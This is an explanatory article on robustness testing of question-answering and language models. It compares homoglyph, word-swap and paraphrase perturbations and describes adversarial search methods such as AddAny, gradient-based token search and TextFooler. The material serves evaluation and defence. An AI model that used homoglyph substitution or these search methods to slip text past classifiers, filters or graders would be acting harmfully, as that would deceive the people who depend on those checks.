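# Character, word and sentence perturbations as stress tests for reading-comprehension models

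## Extractive question answering and the ways its text is perturbed

In extractive question answering, a program receives a passage and a question and must answer with one continuous stretch of words from the passage. Researchers also call this natural language processing task reading comprehension or machine comprehension.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) open their paper on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, *SQuAD*, with a passage about weather that defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". One question on the passage is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The correct answer is the word "gravity" in the passage, which is called the answer span. To find it, a reader has to connect "causes" with "under" and see that "under" here introduces a cause rather than a location. Spans can be longer than one word,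 such as "within a cloud", the answer to a question about where droplets collide with ice crystals.

A model can get questions like these right for poor reasons. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) points out that matching keywords and looking for an answer of the right type will do well on average if those cues usually work. So researchers change the text and ask the question again. A change is a perturbation if the correct answer should stay the same. *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Winston Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021) compares perturbations of characters, words and sentences on the same questions.

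### From word probabilities to a score

The answer to a SQuAD question can be any span of words in the passage. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) reports an average paragraph length of 122 words, which allows 7,503 possible spans. Models keep this manageable by giving each word two probabilities, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there.

In BERT, a language model from Google, the calculation is short. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, have the network turn each word $i$ into a list of numbers $T_i$, which also reflects the words around it. Training on question answering produces one further list, $S$, for starts. The model multiplies $S$ and $T_i$ entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product), then converts these sums into probabilities that add up to one over the whole passage:

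$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

Another list, $E$, does the same for ends. To turn the probabilities into an answer, a model needs a rule for pairing a start with an end. BiDAF, an earlier model introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), picks the start and end whose probabilities have the highest product, as long as the end does not come before the start. Suppose the start probability is 0.7 for "gravity" and 0.2 for "under", and the end probability for "gravity" is 0.9. Then "gravity" scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, "under gravity" scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the model returns "gravity".

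BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer separately, so a perturbation can move one without moving the other. The model then returns all the text between them. Jia and Liang give this as the reason BiDAF sometimes answered with spans longer than any answer in SQuAD's development set.

Two scores are standard. Exact match gives a prediction one point if it equals any of the reference answers and nothing otherwise. F1 measures how far the words of the two overlap. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a disagreement between "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", which will do as an example. Take the shorter phrase as the reference and the longer one as the prediction:

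- Exact match is 0, since the two phrases differ.
- The prediction has four words once "the" is gone, and two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5.
- The reference has two words and the prediction contains both, so recall is 2/2 = 1.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67.

When a question has several reference answers, its F1 is the highest score against any of them, and the final figure is the average over all questions. Neither exact match nor F1 weights words by importance. If the right answer is "19 October 1512" and a model returns "19 October 1521", two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67, the same as for the harmless extra words about the monsoon. People also lose points for wording. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', they got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test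 set, and most of the mismatches were due to inessential words.

### SQuAD and TriviaQA

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a score based on the links between pages). They kept the paragraphs of at least 500 characters. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers. They were encouraged to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. This gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. For the development and test questions, the researchers collected at least two more answers each. According to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), a later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 questions that cannot be answered from the passage.

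The question writers still had the paragraph in front of them, and their wording reflects this to some extent. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 questions by hand and found that a third required recognizing a synonym, such as "called" in the question for "referred" in the passage. In 64.1%, the grammar of the question differed from that of the answer sentence. But only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

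Joshi and colleagues built TriviaQA in the opposite order, starting with 95,956 question-answer pairs that trivia enthusiasts had written for 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and then looking for passages. They ran each question through Bing, collected the Wikipedia articles on people and things it mentions, and kept only the documents that contained the answer. Pairing each question with each of its documents gives roughly 650,000 question-answer-document triples. Winston Wu and colleagues describe TriviaQA as over 650,000 crowdsourced pairs, but that number counts triples, and no crowdworkers wrote the questions. The documents average 2,895 words, and answering a question requires several sentences about three times as often as in SQuAD.

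TriviaQA doesn't mark where in a document the answer is, so Joshi and colleagues trained BiDAF on the first place the answer string occurs, even though the text there may not support the answer. For example, one question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign. A sentence that introduces *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film contains the correct string but doesn't mention the campaign. On inspection, the documents contained the evidence needed to answer 79.7% of questions in the Wikipedia part and 75.4% in the web part. A model that answers any of the remaining fifth or so of Wikipedia questions correctly has therefore guessed, even on unperturbed text. BiDAF reached 40% exact match on the Wikipedia part, against 68% on SQuAD. The missing evidence presumably explains some of the gap, as do long documents and harder questions.

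### How BiDAF with ELMo and BERT read text

Both models are long out of date, but they read text in usefully different ways, and Winston Wu and colleagues tested both.

BiDAF first represents each word with two lists of numbers. A small network computes one from the word's letters. The other is the word's embedding, which comes from a lookup table of ready-made embeddings called GloVe. Embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, so words from similar sentences end up with similar numbers. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step, then passes over the text in both directions and adjusts each word's numbers to suit its neighbours. The model compares every passage word with every question word, and uses the similarities to find which question words are relevant to each passage word and which passage words matter most to the question. Further LSTM layers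 lead to the start and end probabilities. Seo and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. Exact match on the development set fell from 67.7 to 65.0 without the letter network and to 55.5 without the word embeddings, so the original BiDAF depended much more on its lookup table than on spelling.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which was designed to supply existing models with better word vectors. ELMo starts from characters alone, using filters that respond to short sequences of letters. It then runs the result through a language model trained on about 30 million sentences to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. As a result, "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan". Because its input is characters, ELMo also produces some vector for a string that never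 occurred in training, whereas a lookup table has none for a word outside its vocabulary. Adding ELMo to an improved BiDAF raised F1 on the SQuAD test set from 81.1 to 85.8.

BERT reads subword tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A procedure called WordPiece splits each word from left to right, always taking the longest entry that fits, as *Between words and characters* (2021) describes. If the vocabulary holds "play" and the ending "ing" but lacks "playing", the word becomes two tokens. If no entry fits what remains of a word, WordPiece replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token, a rule that *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) states formally. BERT then processes the question and passage as one sequence, and in each layer the numbers representing a token can draw on those of every other token, to the left and to the right. Before training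 BERT to answer questions, Devlin and colleagues picked out 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals. (SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so this training text quite possibly included many of them in unperturbed form.) They then trained it on SQuAD, where it reached an F1 of 93.2 on the test set. A year earlier Jia and Liang had given human performance as 91.2, so by that measure there was little left to learn from unperturbed questions.

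### Three versions of a sentence, and who chooses the change

Winston Wu and colleagues show what their perturbations do to a sentence about physics. Its opening words are enough to see the differences:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The connection between macroscopic nonconservative forces and microscopic conservative forces is described |
| Character | Thе cоnnеctiоn bеtwееn macrоscоpic nоncоnsеrvativе fоrcеs and micrоscоpic cоnsеrvativе fоrcеs is dеscribеd |
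| Word | The connection between macroscopic nonconservative forces and **insects** conservative **troops** is **referred** |
| Sentence | The **link** between macroscopic **non-conservative** forces and microscopic conservative forces is described |

The character version looks like the original by design. It contains homoglyphs, characters that look like others but have different computer codes. In the row above, every "o" and "e" is a Cyrillic letter. These make up about a quarter of the letters, the same share as in the 2021 comparison. The word version replaces words with their nearest neighbours, the words with the closest embeddings. "Troops" could replace "forces" in a military history, but it doesn't fit this physics passage. GloVe has only one embedding for "forces", and a program that looks up the nearest neighbour ignores the subject of the passage. The sentence version comes from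 an automatic paraphraser. Other experiments leave the existing text unchanged and add a distractor sentence, which resembles the question but does not answer it, as in Jia and Liang's AddSent method.

The programs that made these three versions applied noise without using the model under test, and the researchers then counted the model's errors. A program can instead search for a damaging change by trying many, measuring how each affects the model, and keeping the one that lowers its performance most. Jia and Liang used both approaches. Their AddOneSent method adds one sentence chosen at random from those that crowdworkers had approved. Their AddAny method starts with ten random common words and works through them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's performance most.

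The error rate under noise estimates how often a model fails on text of that kind. After a search, the error rate measures how often someone deliberately looking for a failure can find one, and it can rise but not fall as the search tries more changes on each question. A model that handles noise well may therefore still have a high error rate after a search.

A search for perturbations can be more effective when it has more access to the model. In black-box testing the experimenter sees only the model's output, which for Winston Wu and colleagues means the answer and the model's confidence in it. AddSent needs only the answers. AddAny needs the probabilities that the model gives to all possible answers, because the F1 of the top answer stays flat through most small changes and then jumps, so it would rarely show whether the search was making progress. An experimenter with access to the model's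 internals can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number in the input would raise the model's error. This is common practice with images, but Jia and Liang did not use gradients, and AddOneSent requires no access to the model at all.

### Valid perturbations and opposite faults

A model's failure on a perturbed example counts against it only if the original answer is still correct. Jia and Liang call an altered example valid if a human would judge its stated answer to be correct for the altered question and passage. Preserving the meaning of the whole passage is a stricter requirement. In the 2021 comparison, two annotators reviewed a sample of 100 perturbed passages and found that word swaps preserved the meaning in 65% of cases. Some of the other 35% may still have been valid, since a question about one sentence can remain answerable even if the next sentence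 no longer makes sense.

The largest check with human readers comes from a different task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-replacement methods against models trained for this task and showed the altered reviews to 378 people, who gave the original label to 71.86% of them. They conclude that the other 28.14% had changed in meaning for human readers, which seems too strong. The same people matched the label on only 88.78% of unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for roughly 17 points and ordinary disagreement for the rest. Agreement also varied widely by method, from 55.4% under BAE and CLARE, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 87.5% under IGA, about the same as for unaltered text.

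Those numbers also reflect a selection effect, because the study used only alterations that had already fooled a model. A search that keeps any change that flips the model's prediction will sometimes keep one that really did turn the review from praise into complaint, so that the new prediction is correct. Random swaps do not have this bias. The percentages probably do not carry over to question answering, where most of a passage is irrelevant to any one question.

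A model can fail on a valid perturbation in two opposite ways. It can be overly sensitive, changing its answer when the meaning has not changed, for instance because "link" has replaced "connection", or overly stable, keeping its answer when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang illustrate the second failure with the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", for which the passage gives Prague. Adding a sentence that says Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881 does not change the correct answer, because the man and the year are different. A model that then returns "Chicago" has treated the added sentence as if it were about Tesla in 1880.

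The name can be confusing, since this model did change its answer, from Prague to Chicago. But it would accept the Chicago sentence whether the name and year were right or wrong. An error count does not separate the two faults, and fixing one could worsen the other, because a model that learns to disregard swapped words may also learn to disregard a swapped name. Replacing words with their nearest GloVe neighbours can test for either fault. Winston Wu and colleagues use it as a change that should leave the answer alone, while Jia and Liang apply it to names and numbers to change the meaning, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and the new sentence no longer answers a question about ABC.

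## How many errors homoglyphs, word swaps and paraphrases cause on the same questions

Winston Wu and colleagues trained BiDAF with ELMo and BERT on ordinary text, then tested them on the same questions with the passages perturbed in three ways. They left the questions and answer spans unchanged, so the correct answer always appeared verbatim in the passage.

For the character version, a program replaced 25% of the characters in the passage with homoglyphs from a Unicode list of look-alikes. For the word version, it replaced a random 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe. For the sentence version, the researchers split each passage into sentences and paraphrased them with the Improved ParaBank Rewriter, which treats paraphrasing as English-to-English machine translation. They skipped any sentence that contained the answer, because the paraphrase might lose it.

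Winston Wu and colleagues took the 25% noise rate from work on other tasks. Heigold and colleagues (2018) had added noise at rates of 5% to 30% in machine translation and grammatical tagging experiments, and Wu and colleagues chose the rate at which the performance curve in that work flattens out. The curve for reading comprehension may well flatten at a different rate.

The BiDAF model came from the AllenNLP software library, with ready-made ELMo vectors. The BERT model was a large version already trained on SQuAD, which was then trained for two more passes through the data. Versions of both models were also trained on perturbed passages, but the counts below are all for models trained on clean passages. Only BERT was tested on a second dataset, the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, which was converted to SQuAD's format after answers without evidence were removed.

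### Error counts and rates

| Data and model | Unperturbed | Homoglyphs | Word swaps | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BiDAF with ELMo | 3,732 (35.3%) | 7,879 (74.5%) | 5,039 (47.7%) | 3,737 (35.4%) |
| SQuAD, BERT | 1,732 (16.4%) | 4,028 (38.1%) | 2,981 (28.2%) | 1,766 (16.7%) |
| TriviaQA, BERT | 6,089 | 7,608 | 6,575 | 6,120 |

The error counts are from the 2021 paper. The percentages are calculated here by dividing each SQuAD count by 10,570, the number of questions that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, list for SQuAD's original development set. Winston Wu and colleagues don't state the total, but it can be checked against another part of their paper, where they trained a small classifier to predict errors. For comparison, they give the share of correct answers, the most common outcome, in six combinations of model and perturbation. With 10,570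 questions in each of four training settings, their pooled error counts reproduce all six shares to two decimals. Totals below about 10,460 or above about 10,596 would not.

They also don't define an error, but it is most likely any answer that isn't an exact match. By these counts BERT got 83.6% of the unperturbed questions right. Elsewhere they report an F1 of 89.96 on 1,000 unperturbed development questions, presumably also for BERT. The two figures are consistent, since F1 gives partial credit.

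The ELMo baseline is odder. It implies 64.7% correct answers, less than the 67.7% exact match that Seo and colleagues got from BiDAF without ELMo, and adding ELMo should have helped. DocQA, another reading-comprehension model that uses ELMo, reached 78.6% exact match on the test set according to Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang. The scoring may have been stricter than usual and compared raw text, since one of the wrong answers printed in the 2021 paper is the word "here" with a stray quotation mark attached. Or the training may have gone badly. Either way, the increases from the first column to the others matter more than the starting level.

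Homoglyphs added the most errors in all three rows, word swaps came second, and paraphrases added almost none. On SQuAD, homoglyphs raised the ELMo model's error rate by 39.2 percentage points and BERT's by 21.7. Word swaps raised them by 12.4 and 11.8 points. Paraphrases added 5 errors for the ELMo model and 34 for BERT, out of more than ten thousand questions. These are net figures. If a paraphrase turns one wrong answer right and another right answer wrong, the count stays the same, so more answers may have changed than the totals show.

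Winston Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT is more robust than ELMo, but note that the two models are not directly comparable. BERT makes fewer errors in every column, but it already makes 2,000 fewer on unperturbed text. Word swaps raised the two error rates by nearly the same amount. The main difference is on homoglyphs, where the ELMo model lost a net 61% of the answers it had got right on unperturbed text and BERT lost 26%, compared with 19% and 14% for word swaps. ELMo's larger loss on homoglyphs may be surprising, since it builds its vectors from single characters and BERT does not.

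On TriviaQA, homoglyphs added 1,519 errors, word swaps 486 and paraphrases 31. These counts can't be converted to rates because the paper doesn't report how many questions were left after filtering, though there must have been at least 7,608. The relative increases were much smaller than on SQuAD. Homoglyphs, for example, raised BERT's errors by 25% on TriviaQA and by 133% on SQuAD. A model that already gets thousands of questions wrong has fewer correct answers to lose. Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses, which could stay correct despite considerable noise.

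### Whether the three tests are equally strong

The ranking is less meaningful because the three tests aren't equally severe. For example, the 2021 paper includes a SQuAD passage in which Maria Skłodowska-Curie "was the first female recipient of the Nobel Prize", and the question is "What was Maria Curie the first female recipient of?" A model can find the answer by matching the words "first", "female" and "recipient".

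If a program swaps each word with a probability of 25%, the probability that all three words stay unchanged is 0.75³, or about 42%. If it instead changes each character with a probability of 25%, the probability that all 20 letters in the three words stay unchanged is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The paraphraser skips the sentence because it contains "Nobel Prize", so paraphrasing never changes the three words.

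More generally, if a quarter of characters change independently, the share of $n$-letter words with at least one changed character is

$$1 - 0.75^n$$

This gives 58% for three-letter words, 76% for five-letter words and 94% for ten-letter words, against a flat 25% in the word test. Even one changed letter matters, because it turns a familiar word into a different string for the computer. Real homoglyph replacement is a little less regular than the formula, since some letters may have no look-alike on the list, but the outcome is similar. In the physics sentence shown earlier, ten of the first twelve words contain a changed letter, compared with three swaps in the word version.

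The number of altered words seems a more relevant measure than the number of altered letters, because the models work with a vector for each word or word fragment. The tests do match in the share of letters changed, since replacing a quarter of the words also replaces roughly a quarter of the letters. However, word swaps concentrate those changes in fewer words than homoglyphs do.

Homoglyphs altered about three times as large a share of words as word swaps did (76% against 25%, for five-letter words). They caused 3.2 times as many extra errors as word swaps for the ELMo model and 1.8 times as many for BERT. Per altered word, homoglyphs therefore caused about as many extra errors as swaps for the ELMo model and fewer for BERT.

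This calculation makes the doubtful assumption that damage grows in proportion to the number of altered words. If the first few changes do most of the harm, homoglyphs would keep much of their effect at a lower rate. A program would have to change only about 5.6% of characters to alter a quarter of five-letter words. Winston Wu and colleagues tested only a 25% rate, so we can't tell from their data which perturbation would do the most damage if each altered the same share of words.

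The paraphrase test was the mildest because the paraphraser never changed the sentence containing the answer. Few SQuAD questions require combining several sentences, and for most of the others, that sentence is enough. The tiny increase in errors is therefore weak evidence that the models can cope with paraphrase.

The exemption for the answer sentence explains the result better than the reason Winston Wu and colleagues give. They say that ordinary paraphrasing, unlike the other two changes, is not a deliberate attack on the sentence. But their program chose the characters and words at random, without regard to what the model relied on, so those changes were no more deliberate than the paraphrasing. They then wrote paraphrases that avoid the words a model relies on most, and these did lower its score.

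### How human readers judged the perturbed passages

Two annotators looked at a random sample of 100 perturbed SQuAD passages. They could not tell the homoglyph versions from the originals. Paraphrasing preserved a passage's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 65% for word swaps. The annotators noted that the word-swapped sentences were often ungrammatical.

Of the three perturbations, homoglyphs harm the models most but don't affect human readers at all. A human reviewer would be least likely to notice them, even though they alter the most words. Whether changing 25% of characters is a larger perturbation than changing 25% of words therefore depends on whether a person or a model is reading the text.

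The check also affects how much the errors count against the models. A reader who sees no difference between a passage and its homoglyph version will give the same answer to both, so all the homoglyph errors are on valid examples. The word-swap errors are harder to interpret because about 35% of the swapped passages lost their meaning, while the error rate rose by only about 12 points. In principle, all the extra errors could come from passages that would also mislead a person.

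That probably understates the models' own mistakes. About 17% of the paraphrased passages also lost their meaning, yet BERT's error rate rose by only 0.3 points, so a damaged passage does not always cause a wrong answer. But paraphrasing only damages sentences away from the answer, while a word swap can fall right next to it. To separate the models' mistakes from the program's, the annotators would have had to answer the questions themselves from the perturbed text.

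The percentages are also rough. Winston Wu and colleagues don't say whether they drew 100 passages for each perturbation or 100 altogether. If they drew 100 for each, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way on the 65% and 7 points on the 83%. If they drew 100 altogether, or about 33 for each, the margins are about 16 and 13 points, and the difference between word swaps and paraphrases could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the two annotators agreed.

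### Character noise in small language models

The comparison covers two models and one task, and first appeared in 2020 in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*. Later experiments have compared character and word perturbations on other tasks, mostly with language models that write their answers instead of selecting a span.

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues perturbed 300 Wikipedia passages and gave them to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues a given text. They replaced characters with random letters, digits or punctuation, and replaced words or tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. In a separate test, they replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database.

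They used two measures. Output divergence is the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation of the original text into its continuation of the perturbed text, divided by the length of the longer one. It is 0 if the two continuations are identical. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, measures how badly the model predicts a sequence of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

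The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the NLL is high if those probabilities are low. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2:

| Measure | Share changed | Characters | Tokens | Words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output divergence | 5% | 0.544 | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.130 |
| Output divergence | 30% | 0.883 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.421 |
| Output divergence | 50% | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.661 | 0.543 |
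| NLL (3.917 if unperturbed) | 5% | 6.096 | 4.806 | 4.674 | 4.212 |
| NLL | 30% | 7.213 | 8.569 | 7.376 | 5.427 |
| NLL | 50% | 6.732 | 10.238 | 8.561 | 6.069 |

Character changes have the largest effect on output divergence at every rate, as in the 2021 comparison. They have the largest effect on NLL only at 5%, while random tokens and random words both have larger effects at 30% and 50%.

The NLL for character perturbations falls as the perturbation rate rises from 30% to 50%, although the text can hardly have become easier to read. The way NLL is calculated may explain the drop. If it is averaged over the perturbed text, as the formula suggests, a random token raises the average because it is unpredictable, while a garbled word breaks into many short fragments that may each be fairly easy to predict. Output divergence seems the better guide here, although neither measure counts wrong answers.

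The table also allows a rough comparison of perturbations that alter similar shares of words. Changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words, not far from the 30% rate for whole-word swaps. At these rates, output divergence is 0.544 for characters, 0.569 for random words and 0.421 for synonyms. So character changes no longer cause more divergence than random word swaps, but they still cause more than synonym swaps. Nearest-neighbour swaps such as "troops" for "forces" presumably fall between synonyms and random words.

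Adding noise to 5% of characters also produced more than half as much divergence as adding it to 50%. If homoglyphs behave the same way in reading comprehension, they would still cause many errors at one character in eighteen, and the per-word calculation above would understate their effect.

The choice of replacement words can matter as much as the level of the perturbation. At the 30% rate, random words raised the NLL by 3.5 and synonyms raised it by 1.5. Chan and colleagues also used a gradient-based search to pick the most harmful replacement tokens. At 30%, the search brought the NLL to 11.03, while random tokens in the same positions brought it to 8.52. All of these are word-level perturbations, so a ranking of levels is a ranking of the programs chosen to represent them.

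Results varied much less between the models. Chan and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the two families' average output divergence never differed by more than about 0.07. All six models are tiny by current standards; the larger Qwen model has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Tasks in which synonyms do more harm

In early 2024 the order came out differently for ChatGPT. Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, asked it to label Amazon product reviews and sentences from film reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and changed a single word in each text. Accuracy fell as follows:

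| Change to one word | Amazon reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.42% | 80.65% |
| Synonym | 57.81% | 38.71% |
| Homoglyphs | 65.36% | 74.19% |
| Typo | 76.36% | 61.29% |
| Homophone, such as "ore" for "or" | 84.45% | 74.19% |

Synonyms did the most harm on both the Amazon reviews and the film reviews. Ouyang and colleagues rank homoglyphs second, ahead of typos. That order is correct for the Amazon reviews, but typos did more harm than homoglyphs on the film reviews.

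The film-review accuracies are weak evidence, however, because three of them (74.19%, 61.29% and 38.71%) are impossible on the stated test set of 1,101 sentences. All four distinct values in that column match scores out of 31, namely 25, 23, 19 and 12 correct. If the experiment used 31 sentences, homoglyphs reduced the number of correct answers by two, typos by six and synonyms by thirteen. The Amazon accuracies after perturbation don't fit the stated 983 reviews either, so they probably come from a smaller sample as well.

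The tests also chose words differently, this time in a way that made synonyms more likely to cause errors. For homoglyphs and homophones, the researchers picked words with VADER, a tool that scores words for sentiment. For synonyms, they used a program by Ren and colleagues (2019), which is designed to find the replacements that shift a classifier's probabilities most. If they ran it as designed, only the synonyms were selected for their effect on a model's output.

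Still, there is good reason to expect synonyms to matter more in this task, because the label of a short review can depend on one word, and a synonym can weaken that word or change its tone. In one of their examples, "a fabric of complex ideas" becomes "a cloth of complex ideas", and ChatGPT's label changes from positive to neutral. The second phrase is clumsy, and a person might like it less too. A homoglyph doesn't change the meaning for anyone who can work out the word. In extractive question answering, by contrast, the answer span is left unchanged, and changing a word elsewhere in the passage often doesn't affect the answer.

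In grading, too, word choice matters, because it is what is being assessed. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) had a language model grade students' answers and found that synonyms reduced its reliability most. Typos and simulated scanning errors did less harm, and paraphrases and odd characters did almost none. The researchers examined two answers that the model had wrongly failed and found that a synonym can change an answer's meaning or break its grammar. The model was then grading a worse answer, so some of the lost reliability is due to the program that substituted the synonyms.

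Instructions may be similarly vulnerable. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zhu and colleagues (2024) perturbed the instructions given to language models at several levels, word changes had the largest effect.

Some newer models are still more vulnerable to altered spelling than to word swaps. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) deals with models that judge the quality of long answers. A character-level search called DeepWordBug changed the verdict of ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, in 25% of test cases, and a word-level search called TextFooler changed it in 15.6%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, was also more vulnerable to altered spelling than to synonyms.

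*perturber* (2026) shows the same order, on a small scale, in 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Typos lowered accuracy by 2.30 points, or about 27 questions, and easily confused words lowered it by 0.85 points, or about 10 questions. The answer options stayed unchanged, so a model could often recover the topic from them.

The task therefore seems to matter more than the model's age. Word changes tend to cause the most errors when the model has to judge or obey the altered words themselves. Long-form judging doesn't quite fit this pattern. A proper test would vary the task while keeping the model and the perturbations fixed, and none of these experiments does that.

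### The closest recent comparison on reading comprehension

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared character, word and sentence perturbations on the same reading-comprehension questions. Such a study could use existing tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many, including character swaps, synonym substitutions and irrelevant sentences added to a question.

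Kostić and colleagues come closest to this comparison, though they did not test character changes. They had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, rewrite 1,000 SQuAD questions in two ways. In one version, it replaced words with synonyms that suited the context and left the answer string in the passage unchanged. For the other, a grammar parser looked for sentences that could be rearranged in one of eight ways, such as from active to passive, and Llama then rearranged them without changing the vocabulary. The researchers tested 23 language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the rewritten versions.

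Synonyms lowered F1 by 3.38 points on average and rearrangement by 2.72. Averaging the exact-match results over the 23 models gives drops of 4.2 points for synonyms and 2.7 for rearrangement. Changing words again lowered scores slightly more than changing sentence structure. The gap was much wider on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points and rearrangement by 1.64.

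Llama's poor substitutions probably account for part of that wider gap. In the researchers' example from MMLU, Llama changed the correct option for a question on Abraham Maslow from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", despite an instruction to preserve technical terms. A student who knows the theory by name could also get that question wrong. On SQuAD, protecting the answer string prevents the worst of these errors, so the SQuAD figures are a better estimate of the effect of synonyms alone.

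Both SQuAD figures differ from those of 2021. Nearest-neighbour swaps added 11.8 points to BERT's error rate, nearly three times as much as synonyms added to Llama's. Newer models may simply be better at handling word changes, but context-sensitive synonyms are also a fairer test than swaps that turn "microscopic" into "insects". The effect of sentence changes grew, from 0.3 points for BERT to 2.7 in the newer test. Exempting the answer sentence may have hidden most of this effect in 2021, since the newer rearrangements could change that sentence. They could perhaps also break up the answer itself, because Kostić and colleagues mention protecting the answer string only for synonyms.

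Larger models tended to lose less F1 on SQuAD, with a correlation between size and loss of −0.47 for synonyms and −0.79 for rearrangement. Four of the 23 models, all smaller members of Google's Gemma 3 family, lost more to rearrangement than to synonyms. The smallest, with 270 million parameters, lost 5.8 points to rearrangement and 2.6 to synonyms.

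## Homoglyphs and misspellings

Computers store every character as a number. The Latin "o" is number 111 and the Cyrillic "о" is number 1086, and a language model receives only the number. The word "force" spelled with a Cyrillic "о" is therefore an unfamiliar string to the model.

### How one Cyrillic letter breaks the match with the question

"Force" is so common in English that it is almost certainly a single entry in BERT's vocabulary. If the "o" is Cyrillic, WordPiece can't use that entry. Since the vocabulary is very unlikely to contain fragments that mix two alphabets, the longest entry that fits is "f". The next step depends on whether the vocabulary includes the Cyrillic "о" as a fragment that can occur inside a word:

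- If it does, that letter becomes a token of its own, and "rce" follows as one, two or three more. One token has turned into three, four or five.
- If it doesn't, WordPiece drops the "f" as well and replaces the whole word with the "unknown" token.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on attacks against automatic fact-checking, describes the same two outcomes. They differ in how much of the word is left. A model might still recover "force" from "f", "rce" and the rest of the sentence, but the unknown token is the same for every word and contains none of the original letters.

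In the 2021 comparison, altered words probably broke into fragments more often than they turned into the same token. BERT still answered about 62% of the SQuAD questions exactly when most words in the passages were altered. Winston Wu and colleagues also found that retraining on homoglyphs helps, which would be surprising if most altered words had become the same token. Neither point is conclusive, since the answer spans were intact and some questions may need little else from the passage.

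These perturbations make it harder for the model to match the passage to the question, which still consists of ordinary tokens. On unperturbed text, BERT represents "recipient" similarly in the question about Maria Curie and in the passage, which helps it find the right sentence. If the passage contains fragments of the word instead, the similarity is weak or absent, and "Nobel Prize" no longer stands out as the answer. The model still has to return some span, and it may return one unrelated to the question. When asked what the West used to justify control over eastern territories, Wu and colleagues' ELMo model answered "here" on the homoglyph passage instead of the correct answer, "Orientalism".

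Search engines similarly depend on matching a query to a page. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, in *Boosting Big Brother*, used unusual character encodings to control which results Google and Bing returned for particular queries.

Splitting words also increases the number of tokens in the passage. If three-quarters of the words in an average SQuAD passage of 122 words become three to five tokens each, the passage grows to roughly 300 to 500 tokens. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, including the question, so it would have to process many of the longer passages in sections, with less context for each.

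### Why reading characters did not protect ELMo

ELMo never needs an unknown token, but it loses a larger share of its correct answers to homoglyphs than BERT does.

Part of the reason is probably that ELMo's filters respond to short sequences of letters, and one foreign letter changes every sequence that includes it. A filter three letters wide processes "for", "orc" and "rce" in "force", and a Cyrillic "о" leaves only "rce" unchanged. When a quarter of all letters are replaced, fewer than half of the three-letter sequences stay intact, and even fewer of the longer ones do.

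A foreign letter substituted into an English word gives the model almost no useful information. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, extended ELMo from 256 characters to 30,000 and trained it on a standard English corpus of a billion words. They then checked which characters had similar embeddings. Apart from a few very common cases, a character's neighbours in the embedding space looked nothing like it. Most of the neighbours of "i" were Chinese characters. Eger and colleagues describe these neighbours as largely random, which makes sense because an English corpus hardly contains such characters. Training can only teach a model that two characters are interchangeable if both occur in similar places.

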